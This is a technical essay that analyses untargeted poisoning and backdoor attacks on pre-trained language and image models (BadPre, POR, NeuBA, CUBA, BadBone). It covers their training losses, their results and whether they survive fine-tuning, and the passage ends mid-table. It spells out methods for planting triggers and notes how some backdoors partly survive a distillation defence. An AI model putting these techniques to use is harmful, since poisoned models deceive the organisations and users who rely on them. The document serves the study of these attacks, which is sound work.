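# Untargeted poisoning attacks that persist through fine-tuning

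## What is an untargeted poison, and what would it mean for one to survive fine-tuning?

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training so that the finished model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the misbehaviour in advance, such as classifying every film review that contains a certain odd word as positive. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. The distinction matters because few organisations train a language model from scratch. They download one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and this can remove whatever an attacker put into the model earlier. One line of argument is that untargeted attacks are more likely to survive fine-tuning because the attacker doesn't need a particular wrong output to persist. A handful of experiments since 2021 bear on this argument.

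### A spam filter built on someone else's model

Suppose a company wants to keep spam out of its customers' inboxes. Its staff have marked a few thousand messages as spam or not spam, which is far too few to teach a model English. So the company downloads a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large amount of general text and released for others to adapt. Most of the early poisoning experiments used BERT, a 2018 Google model pre-trained largely by guessing words hidden from sentences in books and Wikipedia. Today's large language models, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes them, are instead pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet, and then go through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and training on human feedback. Neither kind of pre-training uses the company's labels.

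The downloaded model works as an encoder, turning each message into a vector of numbers called a representation. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) attacks a version of BERT that uses 768 numbers for each token. A special marker at the front of the text also gets a vector, which by convention represents the whole message. The company then adds a classification head, a small layer with random initial weights that turns the representation into a label. Finally, it fine-tunes the model by training the encoder and head together on the labelled messages until most of the predicted labels are correct.

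Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, put this in symbols. Write f for the encoder, with parameters θ_f, and g for the head, with parameters θ_g. The filter's label for a message x is

y = g(f(x; θ_f); θ_g)

and fine-tuning looks for the pair (θ_f, θ_g) with the lowest loss on the company's mail, starting θ_f from the downloaded values and θ_g from random ones. The label depends on the message only through f(x), so whoever controls the representation controls the verdict. Yet an attacker who tampers with f cannot see g, because g does not exist until the company makes it. Nor does f stay put. In image recognition people often retrain only the last layers of a downloaded model, whereas fine-tuning for text, as Shen and colleagues point out, usually retrains every parameter.

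Shen and colleagues illustrate the threat with spam detection. An attacker publishes a poisoned model in a public repository. A firm downloads it, fine-tunes it on spam data and offers the result to email services. The attacker then gets spam past the filter. The attacker never sees the firm's data and has no say in the fine-tuning.

### Poisons, triggers and clean performance

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) classifies 65 papers partly by what the attacker can corrupt. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data, and the victim trains on it using their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training procedure or the weights and hands over the resulting model. The spam scenario is model poisoning, even if the attacker did the damage with bad examples in a corpus, because the attacker ran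 the training. The distinction affects how much an experiment can prove. A model poisoner can rewrite the training objective at will but has to get somebody to download the result, while a data poisoner only has to get bad text into a corpus but doesn't control the training.

Most poisons in this literature take effect only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a rare word, a phrase or a sentence structure. Researchers usually call such a poison a backdoor. On inputs without a trigger, the model should perform as well as an unpoisoned one, and clean performance measures this. For instance, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned BERT to detect spam in the Enron collection of emails, and it scored 98.7 out of 100 on clean messages (by macro F1, which accounts for missed spam and false alarms in both classes). An unpoisoned BERT also scored 98.7, so a company testing the filter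 on ordinary email would not notice the poison.

### Counting success before and after

Fendley and colleagues define success with a function F that compares the model's prediction y′ with the true label y. For an untargeted attack,

F = 1 if y′ ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

For a targeted attack with chosen label y_t,

F = 1 if y′ = y_t, and 0 otherwise.

The attack success rate, ASR, is the average of F over the triggered test inputs. For persistence they take any modification δ of the poisoned model M, such as fine-tuning or a defence, and compute the success rate again:

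persistence under δ = ASR(δ(M)).

A small example with invented counts shows how much the two functions can differ. Suppose the company's filter sorts mail into three folders (spam, personal and newsletters), and an attacker has poisoned it to put messages with a trigger in "personal". Ten spam messages carry the trigger. The company then fine-tunes the filter again on new, clean mail.

| Ten triggered spam messages | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
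|---|---|---|
| Filed under "personal" (the attacker's choice) | 8 | 3 |
| Filed under "newsletters" | 1 | 4 |
| Filed under "spam" (correct) | 1 | 3 |
| Targeted success rate | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Untargeted success rate | 0.9 | 0.7 |

For the same model and the same ten answers, persistence is 0.3 by the targeted function and 0.7 by the untargeted one. Fine-tuning has mostly stopped the trigger from producing the answer "personal", but the filter still fails to classify most of these messages as spam.

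Some of that gap comes from how successes are counted. If none of the messages truly belongs in the attacker's chosen folder, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted rate can't be lower than the targeted rate. We can therefore learn little about which poison is tougher by comparing an untargeted poison's 0.7 with a different, targeted poison's 0.3, unless both are scored by the same function.

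The untargeted rate also counts random errors and ordinary mistakes as successes. A filter that picks among k labels at random has an untargeted success rate of 1 − 1/k and a targeted one of 1/k, or 0.75 and 0.25 for four folders. In a plain spam filter, which has only two labels, a spam message can be misfiled in just one way, so the two functions coincide. An unpoisoned filter that misfiles one message in ten has an untargeted success rate of 0.1. The rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a clean model fine-tuned in the same way and given the same triggered messages. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) includes such a control. On a two-label sentiment task, the clean model had 92% accuracy when triggers were present, while the poisoned model's accuracy fell to 51%.

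The targeted function has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the true label. If five of ten messages were legitimate and the attacker's label was "not spam", an unpoisoned filter that classified every message correctly would score 0.5. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by testing a trigger only on inputs that do not belong to the target class. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the resulting measure the label flip rate in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*.

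Persistence measures how strong a poison is after fine-tuning, not how much it weakened. A poison that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 has the same persistence as one that was at 0.7 all along. The value also applies only to one particular δ. A poison might survive a short round of fine-tuning on a thousand messages but vanish in a longer round on a million, so "it survives fine-tuning" always means that it survived the specific fine-tuning someone ran.

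In a task-blind attack, the attacker poisons a pre-trained model without knowing the downstream task. The model has no classification head or output classes yet, so nobody can measure the attack's success rate on a task such as spam filtering until after fine-tuning. The same number therefore measures both the attack's success and its persistence.

### The claim that untargeted poisons last

An attacker can't assume that a poison will survive fine-tuning. Networks that learn a new task tend to lose part of what they learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) lists resistance to it among the goals that a backdoor in a pre-trained model has to meet. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that certain fine-tuning settings removed earlier backdoors of this type. Fendley and colleagues report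 that fine-tuning on clean examples completely removed one backdoor that reacted to headlines from future events, but they cite eleven other papers to show that it does not protect against every poison.

In some cases where the poison survives fine-tuning, they write, its persistence is a by-product of being strongly embedded. In others the attacker designed it to persist, for example by making the attack untargeted, so that the goal is to "push the output away, in any direction, from its desired value". For this they cite BadPre (Chen and colleagues), POR, short for "predefined output representation" (Shen and colleagues), and NeuBA, a neuron-level backdoor attack (Zhang and colleagues).

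The claim is plausible because, in the three-folder example, a targeted poison has to keep the trigger tied to one folder through all the changes that fine-tuning makes, whereas an untargeted poison only has to keep triggered spam out of one folder. However, the review states the claim in a single sentence and does not compare targeted and untargeted versions of the same poison. Of the three attacks, only BadPre really fits the description of pushing the output in "any direction". POR and NeuBA each drive the representation of a triggered text to one exact vector that the attacker has picked beforehand, leaving open only which label the victim's head will attach to that vector.

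### Three meanings of "untargeted"

So the word refers to at least two mechanisms in this sentence of the review, and it has a third use elsewhere in the poisoning literature.

BadPre presents an untargeted attack, which it defines as one in which the model will "predict any labels but the correct one" when a trigger is present. As evidence, it reports a fall in performance on triggered inputs across ten downstream tasks for which BERT was fine-tuned. Such a fall does not fully meet the definition. An accuracy of 51% on a two-label task is an untargeted success rate of 49%, which is about chance, whereas the stated aim was a model that is always incorrect on triggered text. This may be enough for an attacker who only wants to make a filter useless on certain messages, but it means the poison has destroyed information about the right answer more than it has taught the model to avoid that answer.

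With POR and NeuBA, every text containing the trigger yields nearly the same vector and hence the same label, but which label depends on the downstream data, the random initialization of the head and how fine-tuning happens to go. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with several random seeds and found that the same trigger led to different labels. In the spam example, the trigger might produce "not spam", which a spammer wants, or "spam", which is useless to them. The attacker learns which by querying the finished filter, and from then on the attack is effectively targeted. Shen and colleagues treat the untargeted version as the easy case and plant several triggers in the hope of reaching every label. Zhang and colleagues in effect use the targeted function with y_t filled in afterwards, and report the best rate for each label across the seeds. Shen and colleagues mostly count how many times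 they must insert a trigger before the label flips. Neither measure can be compared directly with the drops in accuracy reported for BadPre.

Other poisons have no trigger and make a model worse at everything. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) call these poisons indiscriminate in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, and distinguish them from backdoors and from attacks on one specific test input. The US standards institute NIST likewise gives "availability poisoning" its own heading in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the notation of Fendley and colleagues, the trigger here is the identity function, which leaves the input unchanged, and the untargeted success rate becomes the ordinary error rate, so an accuracy of 0.9 is a success rate of 0.1. These poisons necessarily reduce clean performance, so the company would see the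 damage in its first round of tests, even if it could not tell the cause.

The evidence on these poisons is the least relevant to whether a poison survives fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues worked with image classifiers and assumed a trustworthy, frozen encoder. They put the poison in the downstream data, and only the head learned from it. Poisoned images equal in number to 3% of the clean training set caused an accuracy drop of 29.5% when the images could look like anything, and of 2.5% when they had to resemble ordinary ones. Because the poison enters during fine-tuning, this design doesn't test whether it would survive fine-tuning. Testing that would require damaging the encoder during pre-training, fine-tuning it on clean data for several tasks, and comparing the results with those of an undamaged encoder fine-tuned the same way.

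## How can a model be taught to be wrong without being told which wrong answer to give?

In BadPre, Chen and colleagues taught BERT to fail by training it on random answers to masked-word prediction, the task from which it had learned English. The task needs no human labeling because each hidden word is itself the right answer. An attacker can therefore keep the task and replace the answers without knowing what anyone will later use the model for.

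### Random answers to a guessing exercise

Chen and colleagues started with the publicly available BERT model and the text of English Wikipedia, about 2.5 billion words. They made a poisoned copy of each training example by inserting a rare word, the trigger, at a random place in the sentence and replacing the correct answer with a random word. For example, if the original sentence is "She poured the ___ into a cup", with the answer "tea", the poisoned copy contains the trigger and might have "bridge" as its answer.

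They then continued BERT's pre-training on the clean and poisoned examples together. In the version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022, Chen and colleagues write the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L = Σ ℓ(F(s), w) + α Σ ℓ(F(s′), w′)

The first sum runs over clean sentences s and their hidden words w, and the second over triggered sentences s′ and their random replacements w′. F is the model, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability F assigns to the listed answer. The first sum keeps BERT working normally when there is no trigger. The weight α sets how much the poisoned examples count, and Chen and colleagues set it to 1. They report training for six passes through the data in one part of the paper and ten in another.

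The second sum contains no instruction to be wrong in any particular way, so it is worth working out what it rewards. Let q(w) be the probability of drawing word w as the random answer. Averaged over the draws, the loss on a triggered sentence s′ is

−Σ q(w) log p(w | s′)

where p(w | s′) is the probability that the model gives to w. This is smallest when p(w | s′) = q(w) for every word. But q is the same for every sentence, whether it is about tea or tax law. So the best the model can do on triggered text is to give the same spread of guesses every time and take nothing from the surrounding words. Random answers, in other words, teach the model that the context stops mattering once the trigger appears.

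That result concerns guesses at hidden words, which a spam filter doesn't make. Its classification head usually reads the vector of the special marker at the front of the text. The masked-word loss never applies directly to that vector, since no word is hidden there, and Chen and colleagues dropped BERT's other original training task, judging whether one sentence follows another, which did train it. Any effect of the poison on the marker's vector must therefore be a side effect of the same layers processing every position in the text. For this step, Chen and colleagues offer only the intuition that wrong representations will probably lead to wrong outputs on later tasks.

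Chen and colleagues also compared the attention weights of a clean and a poisoned BERT on a sentence containing the trigger. These weights determine how much each word contributes to the vectors of the others. The weights looked alike in the first ten layers, but in the last two, the poisoned model gave more weight to the trigger. They take this as confirmation that the backdoor acts in the deeper layers, though one example can't show how general the pattern is.

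The victim then fine-tunes the released model on labelled data for their own task. Chen and colleagues once call this data "poisoned" in the conference version, which would mean the experiment could not test whether the attack persists. The word is probably a slip, since their attacker has no control over the model after releasing it, and the earlier version reports the same scores without that word.

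### What happened on ten tasks

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned BERT for ten tasks, eight of them from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. On inputs without a trigger, most scores were within about 1% of ordinary BERT's, and accuracy on film reviews was slightly higher (92.43 against 91.74). Question answering scores fell by just under 4%. The largest drop was on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 65.70 to 60.65, or 7.69% in relative terms. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues suggested that the trigger words may have conflicted with the clean text. In the conference version, they attributed the drop to default training settings that may not have suited the poisoned model.

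The scores looked very different when every test input contained a trigger. For tasks with two pieces of text, the table shows the result with the trigger in the first one.

| Task | Measure | Clean model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is this sentence acceptable English? | Matthews correlation | 32.30 | 0 |
| SST-2: is this film review positive? | accuracy | 92.20 | 51.26 |
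| MRPC: do these sentences mean the same? | accuracy | 81.37 | 31.62 |
| STS-B: how similar are these sentences? | Pearson correlation | 87.95 | 60.11 |
| QQP: are these questions duplicates? | accuracy | 86.59 | 54.34 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open the other? | accuracy | 83.92 | 33.02 |
| QNLI: does this sentence answer the question? | accuracy | 90.06 | 50.54 |
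| RTE: does one sentence follow from the other? | accuracy | 66.43 | 47.29 |
| SQuAD V2.0: find the answer in a passage | F1 | 74.95 | 60.94 |
| CoNLL-2003: find and label names | task score | 87.95 | 40.94 |

These are large drops after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, across tasks that have little in common. Chen and colleagues describe them as drops of "up to 100%". The 100% is a relative fall in two measures, CoLA's correlation and MRPC's F1, and neither result means that every answer was wrong.

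CoLA's correlation runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Random guessing averages zero, and giving every sentence the same label scores zero by convention, although Chen and colleagues interpret a score of zero as worse than random guessing. The clean model's score also fell, from 54.17 without triggers to 32.30 with them. An odd word in the middle of a sentence can make acceptable English unacceptable, so some answers counted as errors may be correct for the altered sentence.

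Scores on SQuAD and the similarity task STS-B fell the least relative to their starting points. SQuAD scores fell by 19 to 29%, depending on the measure and on where the trigger was inserted. That doesn't show that the model still found most of the answers, because SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer, and even a model that never answered would get credit for those.

### When the wrong answers were antonyms

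Chen and colleagues also tried pairing each triggered sentence with an antonym of the hidden word instead of a random word, so that a sentence about hot soup would have "cold" as its answer. When they fine-tuned this model for the eight GLUE tasks, the attack had almost no effect. Accuracy on SST-2 was 92.32, against 91.74 for the clean model. The largest relative drop was 4.17%, on MRPC.

They hypothesise that this happens because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts. Older methods of turning words into vectors have trouble distinguishing synonyms from antonyms for the same reason. Teaching BERT to predict "cold" in place of "hot" might therefore barely change its representation of the sentence.

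The loss suggests a related explanation. To produce the antonym of a hidden word, a model still has to infer the hidden word from its context, so it must keep information about the sentence that fine-tuning can later use. When the target answers are random, keeping that information doesn't lower the loss on inputs that contain a trigger. On this account, the poison transfers because it erases this information, and training the model to give wrong answers during pre-training isn't enough by itself.

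The control has a problem, however. For seven of the eight tasks, the clean model's scores in this comparison are identical to its scores on text without triggers. On CoLA, Chen and colleagues list 54.17 for the clean model and 54.86 for the antonym model, although they found elsewhere that triggers lower a clean model's score to 32.30. The antonym model's two STS-B scores, 87.91 and 87.50, are identical to those of the random-word model on clean text. The antonym training may have taught BERT to ignore the trigger. But some of these numbers may also come from inputs without triggers, in which case they aren't evidence that the attack failed. The control would be worth repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

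### One wrong label instead of many

If the trigger makes BERT ignore the rest of the text, a fine-tuned classifier has little left to base its decision on, so it should give nearly every triggered input the same label. The published scores let us check this for MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

Count everything as a percentage of all test pairs. Let TP be the true paraphrases that the model labels "paraphrase", and TN the non-paraphrases that it labels "not a paraphrase". FP and FN are the two kinds of error: non-paraphrases labelled "paraphrase", and paraphrases labelled "not a paraphrase". Then

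accuracy = TP + TN

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The poisoned model had an F1 of 0 on triggered pairs, so it had no true positives and labelled every true paraphrase "not a paraphrase". Its accuracy of 31.62% therefore came entirely from non-paraphrases that it labelled correctly.

The clean model's scores limit how many of the pairs could be non-paraphrases. On text without triggers, it had an accuracy of 82.35% and an F1 of 88.00%. Its errors, FP + FN, therefore made up 17.65% of the pairs, and putting that into the formula for F1 gives TP = 64.7% and TN = 17.6%. Non-paraphrases are TN + FP, so even if all the errors were false positives, non-paraphrases would make up at most 17.6% + 17.65%, or about 35.3% of the pairs.

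So between 31.6% and 35.3% of the pairs were non-paraphrases, and the poisoned model labelled 31.6% of all pairs correctly. It could therefore have output "paraphrase" on at most 3.7% of all pairs. If the clean model's two scores come from the same run, the poisoned model gave at least 96% of triggered pairs the same label, "non-paraphrase".

RTE fits this pattern. The poisoned model scored 47.29 whether the trigger was in the first sentence or the second, while the clean model's accuracy moved from 66.43 to 61.01. A classifier that always outputs the same label would score the same wherever the trigger was. On QNLI the two scores were nearly constant, at 50.54 and 50.61. The accuracy of a constant-label classifier equals that label's share of the test set. If this reading is right, one label should account for 47.29% of the RTE pairs and one for about 50.5% of the QNLI pairs, which readers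 can check against the datasets. Accuracy alone can't establish those shares, whereas accuracy and F1 together nearly do for MRPC.

RIPPLe, a targeted attack from 2020, ties its trigger to positive words so that film reviews containing the trigger are classified as positive. Chen and colleagues compared it with BadPre, which is designed to produce any wrong label. On SST-2, accuracy on triggered reviews was 51.95% with RIPPLe and 51.15% with BadPre. These scores reveal little about which kind of attack was used. They also don't prove that the outputs were alike, since random guessing between two labels would also give about 50%. On QNLI, a task unrelated to positive words, RIPPLe left accuracy at 83.80%, while BadPre lowered it to 50.54%.

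The poisoned model didn't give a constant output on every task. On QQP it had an accuracy of 54.34 and an F1 of 61.67. If it had always output "not a duplicate", its F1 would have been 0, and if it had always output "duplicate", an accuracy of 54.34 would have come with an F1 of 70.4. The same arithmetic as for MRPC implies that it labelled between 77% and 82% of the pairs "duplicate", which is a strong bias but not a constant output. On STS-B, a constant score would have no correlation with human judgements of similarity, but the model's correlation was still 60.11, so the trigger reduced the model's ability to judge similarity without eliminating it.

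Fendley and colleagues describe this type of attack as a push away from the right output "in any direction", which fits the pre-training better than the result. The random words have no common direction, but if the triggered texts end up with similar representations, whatever head the victim trains will tend to put them all on the same side of its boundary. This seems to have happened on MRPC. The attacker chooses the shared representation in POR and NeuBA, but not in BadPre.

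This also makes the size of the damage partly a matter of luck. On MRPC the poisoned model settled on the rarer label, and 68% of its outputs were wrong. If it had settled on "paraphrase", the poison would have erased just as much, but only 32 to 35% of the outputs would have been wrong. The clean model was wrong on about 19% of the pairs under the same triggers.

### Spreading the errors over several classes

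Image classifiers show a similar collapse. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *CUBA*, tested an earlier untargeted attack whose loss only drives triggered images away from their correct class. Of 1,000 triggered images from one class, 890 ended up in a single wrong class. Wu and Zhang attribute this to a shortcut, since the easiest way to leave the correct class is to move to the nearest alternative. This collapse differs from the one on MRPC because images from another class might have a different nearest alternative. Still, the attack behaved much like a targeted one, even though nobody chose the wrong class in advance.

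CUBA, short for controlled untargeted backdoor attack, is an attempt to prevent this. The attacker trains an image classifier together with a second network that adds a faint pattern to images as the trigger. A classifier gives each class t a raw score z_t, and the list of scores is a vector z. Wu and Zhang first scale this vector to length 1, giving z̃, and then train triggered images of true class y with the loss

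L = −Σ_{t≠y} log [ exp(z̃_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z̃_j/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to class t, and τ controls how sharply differences in score turn into differences in probability. The sum includes every class except the correct one, so the loss is lowest when the wrong classes share the probability equally and the correct class gets as little as possible. Scaling the vector stops the network from making one wrong score very large. When the wrong classes are almost equally probable, small differences between images can decide which one the network predicts. The network gives the same image the same label each time, but the wrong label varies from image to image.

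BadPre's random words train a model to ignore its input, while CUBA's loss depends on the correct class, y, so the model has to recognise that class to avoid it. The attacker therefore has to know the classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting model misclassified 99.79% of triggered images, whereas a model that ignored the images would misclassify only 90%. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.49%, against 93.91% for an unpoisoned model. Wu and Zhang can also restrict the errors to five or two chosen classes, and when they did, the model assigned more than 99.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to those classes.

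To measure how widely the errors spread, they define a dispersibility score

DS = 1 − √( Σ_j (p_j − 1/H)² / H )

where H is the number of permitted classes and p_j is the share of successful attacks that land in class j. A perfectly even spread scores 1. The score for total collapse is not 0, however. With ten classes it is 0.70, and the earlier attack that sent 890 images to one class scored 0.73. The full version of CUBA scored 0.927 on CIFAR-10, which is clearly better but well short of even. With 100 classes the floor rises to 0.90, so CUBA's 0.971 on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it sounds.

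The score has another weakness when images from all classes are pooled. A model that labelled every cat a deer, every deer a dog and so on would use each label equally often and get a perfect score, even though it gave each class one fixed wrong answer. Counting labels within one true class at a time, as Wu and Zhang did for the earlier attack, avoids this.

None of these results involve a later task, because the attacker trains the finished classifier and the victim uses it as is. The nearest thing to a test of persistence is a defence called neural attention distillation, in which the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the poisoned model to match the copy's internal activity. CUBA's success rate was 81.39% after two passes through the data and 66.89% after ten. By then accuracy on clean images had fallen to 77.34%, so the defence was also damaging the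 classifier. Much of the attack's effect can therefore survive some further training on the same task with the same classes.

Wu and Zhang also removed neurons that clean images did not activate. After they removed 90% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, accuracy on clean images was 25.28% and the attack success rate was 17.48%. If any wrong label counts as a success, the model classified more than 82% of the triggered images correctly, which is hard to reconcile with its much lower accuracy on clean ones. Either the success rate counts only errors that fall in a small permitted set, as in the restricted versions of the attack, or it is a mistake.

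### Naming a wrong answer for each class

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes both a targeted and an untargeted attack on pre-trained image models. The victim learns a visual prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. The prompt is a border of pixels added around every image, which steers the model towards a new task while its weights stay frozen. The model still outputs the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, the collection it was pre-trained on, so the victim also needs a mapping from some of those classes to the new labels.

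The attacker rehearses this process on similar data. In one phase the attacker freezes the model and learns a prompt, as the victim will. In the next, the attacker freezes the prompt and trains the model's weights on the combined loss

L = γ L_triggered + β L_clean + α L_pre-training

The last two terms preserve performance on the new task and on ImageNet. In the main experiments, all three weights are 1, and the attacker runs the two phases twice.

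For the untargeted version, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the triggered images. One replaces the correct class with a random other class. The other numbers the N classes and moves each label to the next one along:

new label = (y + 1) mod N

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a fairly small image network, the model misclassified 65.06% of the triggered images when poisoned with the random labels and 92.38% with the shifted labels. An unpoisoned model with a learned prompt already misclassified 50.88% of them, so the random labels added only about 14 percentage points.

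Shifted labels worked best by a wide margin, but they prescribe exactly one wrong answer for each class, even though an untargeted scoring rule accepts any other error as well. Random labels come closer to teaching a model to be wrong without specifying how, and they did poorly. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so a model that gave every triggered image the same label would have been wrong 90% of the time, while the model trained on random labels was wrong only 65.06% of the time. The random words in BadPre had a much stronger effect relative to what was possible, but it's hard to say why because the two experiments differ in so many ways (text versus images, billions of words versus 5,000 triggered pictures, fine-tuning versus prompts).

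Across three models and three datasets, the shifted labels produced misclassification rates between 92.38% and 97.80%. The poisoned models were also much more accurate than clean ones on images without triggers, which would give a victim good reason to be pleased with them. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy with a prompt rose from 54.10% to 86.14%, because the attacker had trained the weights on examples of the victim's task.

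This requires the attacker to know the task and the victim to use the expected label mapping. Yang and colleagues relaxed the first condition by developing the attack on STL-10, a different photo dataset with similar classes, before testing it on CIFAR-10. The targeted attack still succeeded on 97.64% of triggered images, but the untargeted misclassification rate dropped to 74.74%, and accuracy on clean images fell below that of the unpoisoned model. In this comparison, the untargeted attack was less robust to the change in data, which is evidence against the idea that accepting any wrong answer is enough to make an attack more robust. However, a label shift may be an unusually demanding kind of untargeted attack, because the model must first identify ten classes correctly.

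BadBone's main results don't test fine-tuning, because the poisoned weights never change after the attacker releases them. Only the defence experiments with neural attention distillation trained the weights further before the untargeted attack. Yang and colleagues used this method to train the poisoned models on 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, then learned a new prompt for CIFAR-10. For ResNet50, a larger network, the misclassification rate fell from 94.88% to 86.72%, compared with 49.20% for a model that was never poisoned. Most of the effect survived, but the training used general pictures rather than the victim's task. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 itself would be a harder test for the poison, because it would correct the model's behaviour on the classes the attacker had tampered with.

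## How does fixing a model's internal representation carry a poison into any later task?

In POR, Shen and colleagues choose a representation in advance and train BERT to produce it for every text that contains a trigger. Any classification head then gets the same input for all triggered text and must output the same label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the task. BadPre's random answers also damage the representation of triggered text, but its attacker doesn't choose what the damaged representation will be.

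### Training against a frozen copy

Shen and colleagues begin with two identical copies of the pre-trained BERT. They freeze one copy, the reference, so that its parameters never change. The other copy, the target, is the one that the attacker will poison and publish. Both copies process the same text, and the loss compares their outputs token by token. Write T_i for the target's vector at token i and T′_i for the reference's. On clean text the loss is

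L_clean = Σ_i MSE(T_i, T′_i)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the matching numbers in two vectors. L_clean is zero when the target reproduces the original BERT exactly.

On text with a trigger, the loss is

L_trigger = Σ_{i not in A} MSE(T_i, T′_i) + Σ_{i in A} MSE(T_i, V)

V is the vector the attacker has chosen, and A is the set of tokens whose vectors the attacker wants to replace. For a classification task, A usually contains only the special marker at the start of the text, so training pulls that marker's vector towards V and keeps all the other vectors unchanged.

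L_clean is essential because a model could otherwise satisfy the part of L_trigger that involves V by producing V for every text. Shen and colleagues note that without L_clean, the representations of ordinary text would also turn into V, leaving the victim with a useless model.

Neither loss uses labels, so the attacker needs only plain text, and not much of it. Shen and colleagues used 100,000 clean samples from a collection of Wikipedia articles and another 20,000 for each of nine triggers.

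*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending against these attacks, measured how completely a trigger determines a text's vector. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a clean BERT, adding a trigger to a text barely changed its vector (0.97), and two different triggered texts were only moderately similar (0.65). In a poisoned BERT, triggered texts had a similarity of 0.08 to clean ones and 0.99 to each other, so their vectors contained almost no information about the texts' content.

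### From one vector to one label

Suppose, for example, that the representation has three numbers instead of 768, and the head of the company's spam filter has weights (0.4, −0.1, 0.2). The head multiplies each number in the representation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. Some heads also add a constant, called a bias, but this one doesn't. A positive score means "spam" and a negative one means "not spam".

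Let the attacker's vector be v = (1, 1, 1). Its score is

0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

The trigger changes any message's representation to v, so the filter gives every triggered message the same score, 0.5, and marks it as spam. A genuine invoice with the representation (−0.7, 0.3, −0.4) scores −0.39 without the trigger, so the filter lets it through. With the trigger, it scores 0.5 and goes to the spam folder. A lottery scam with the representation (0.9, −0.2, 0.5) scores 0.48 without the trigger and 0.5 with it, so the filter marks it as spam either way.

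If the attacker had tied a second trigger to −v = (−1, −1, −1), any message containing that trigger would score −0.5 and get the label "not spam".

The attack can work even if fine-tuning changes the vector. Zhao and colleagues stress that fine-tuning inevitably shifts a model's output representations. If it moved the triggered vector from (1, 1, 1) to (0.8, 1.1, 0.9), the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.39, but the label would still be "spam". The poison keeps its effect as long as triggered texts all stay on the same side of the head's boundary.

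### Why the label is unknown until the head exists

The attacker picks v before anyone has trained a head, so the weights (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) don't exist yet. If the company's head had ended up with the weights (−0.3, 0.1, −0.4) instead, v would have scored −0.6 and every triggered message would have been labeled "not spam". Both filters could sort ordinary mail equally well, since the encoder adapts along with the head.

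Shen and colleagues call an untargeted attack "straightforward" in this setting because, whichever label a trigger produces, the attacker can add that trigger to messages from another class. A targeted attack is harder because one of the triggers has to produce the label the attacker wants, and nobody can arrange this in advance.

To reach as many labels as possible, they give each of their triggers a different vector. For two labels they use a vector and its opposite. If the head's scores for V are

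G(V) = W·V + B

with weights W and biases B, the attacker would like another vector whose scores are −G(V). The attacker controls only the vector, and −V gives −W·V + B, which Shen and colleagues take to be as close as anyone can get. The bias is what can go wrong. In the spam example, a bias of 0.7 would raise the two scores from 0.5 and −0.5 to 1.2 and 0.2, and both triggers would then produce "spam". Opposite vectors get opposite labels there only if the bias is smaller than 0.5 in either direction.

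For tasks with more than two labels, Shen and colleagues tried two sets of vectors made up of 1s and −1s. POR-1 divides the 768 positions into eight blocks and switches them from −1 to 1 one block at a time, which gives nine vectors. POR-2 uses three larger blocks and every combination of signs, which gives eight. They poisoned and fine-tuned BERT ten times with each set. On a news dataset with four topics, the POR-1 triggers reached 75% of the labels on average and the POR-2 triggers 95%. Both sets reached a smaller share of the labels on a dataset with nine classes.

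If each trigger were assigned one of four labels at random, nine triggers would cover 92% of the labels on average and eight would cover 90%. POR-1 did worse than chance, probably because neighbouring vectors in its sequence differ in only one of their eight blocks and so tend to get the same label. POR-2 did slightly better than chance on the news dataset and matched it, at 90%, on another four-class dataset.

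POR is untargeted only with respect to the label, because L_trigger penalises any representation of a triggered text other than V. It depends on model poisoning, because someone who can only add text to a corpus cannot add V to the victim's loss.

### How POR did on real tasks

Shen and colleagues poisoned five BERT models with one trigger each and fine-tuned them on nine two-label datasets, typically with 8,000 training examples. The table lists the datasets from shortest to longest average text, with the average number of trigger insertions needed to flip a label.

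| Dataset | What the model judges | Average insertions needed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 1.00 |
| Twitter | abusive language | 1.14 |
| OffensEval | abusive language | 1.00 |
| Amazon | sentiment of product reviews | 1.30 |
| Jigsaw | abusive language | 1.54 |
| Yelp | sentiment of business reviews | 1.29 |
| IMDB | sentiment of film reviews | 1.53 |
| Enron | spam | 5.02 |
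| Ling-Spam | spam | 6.17 |

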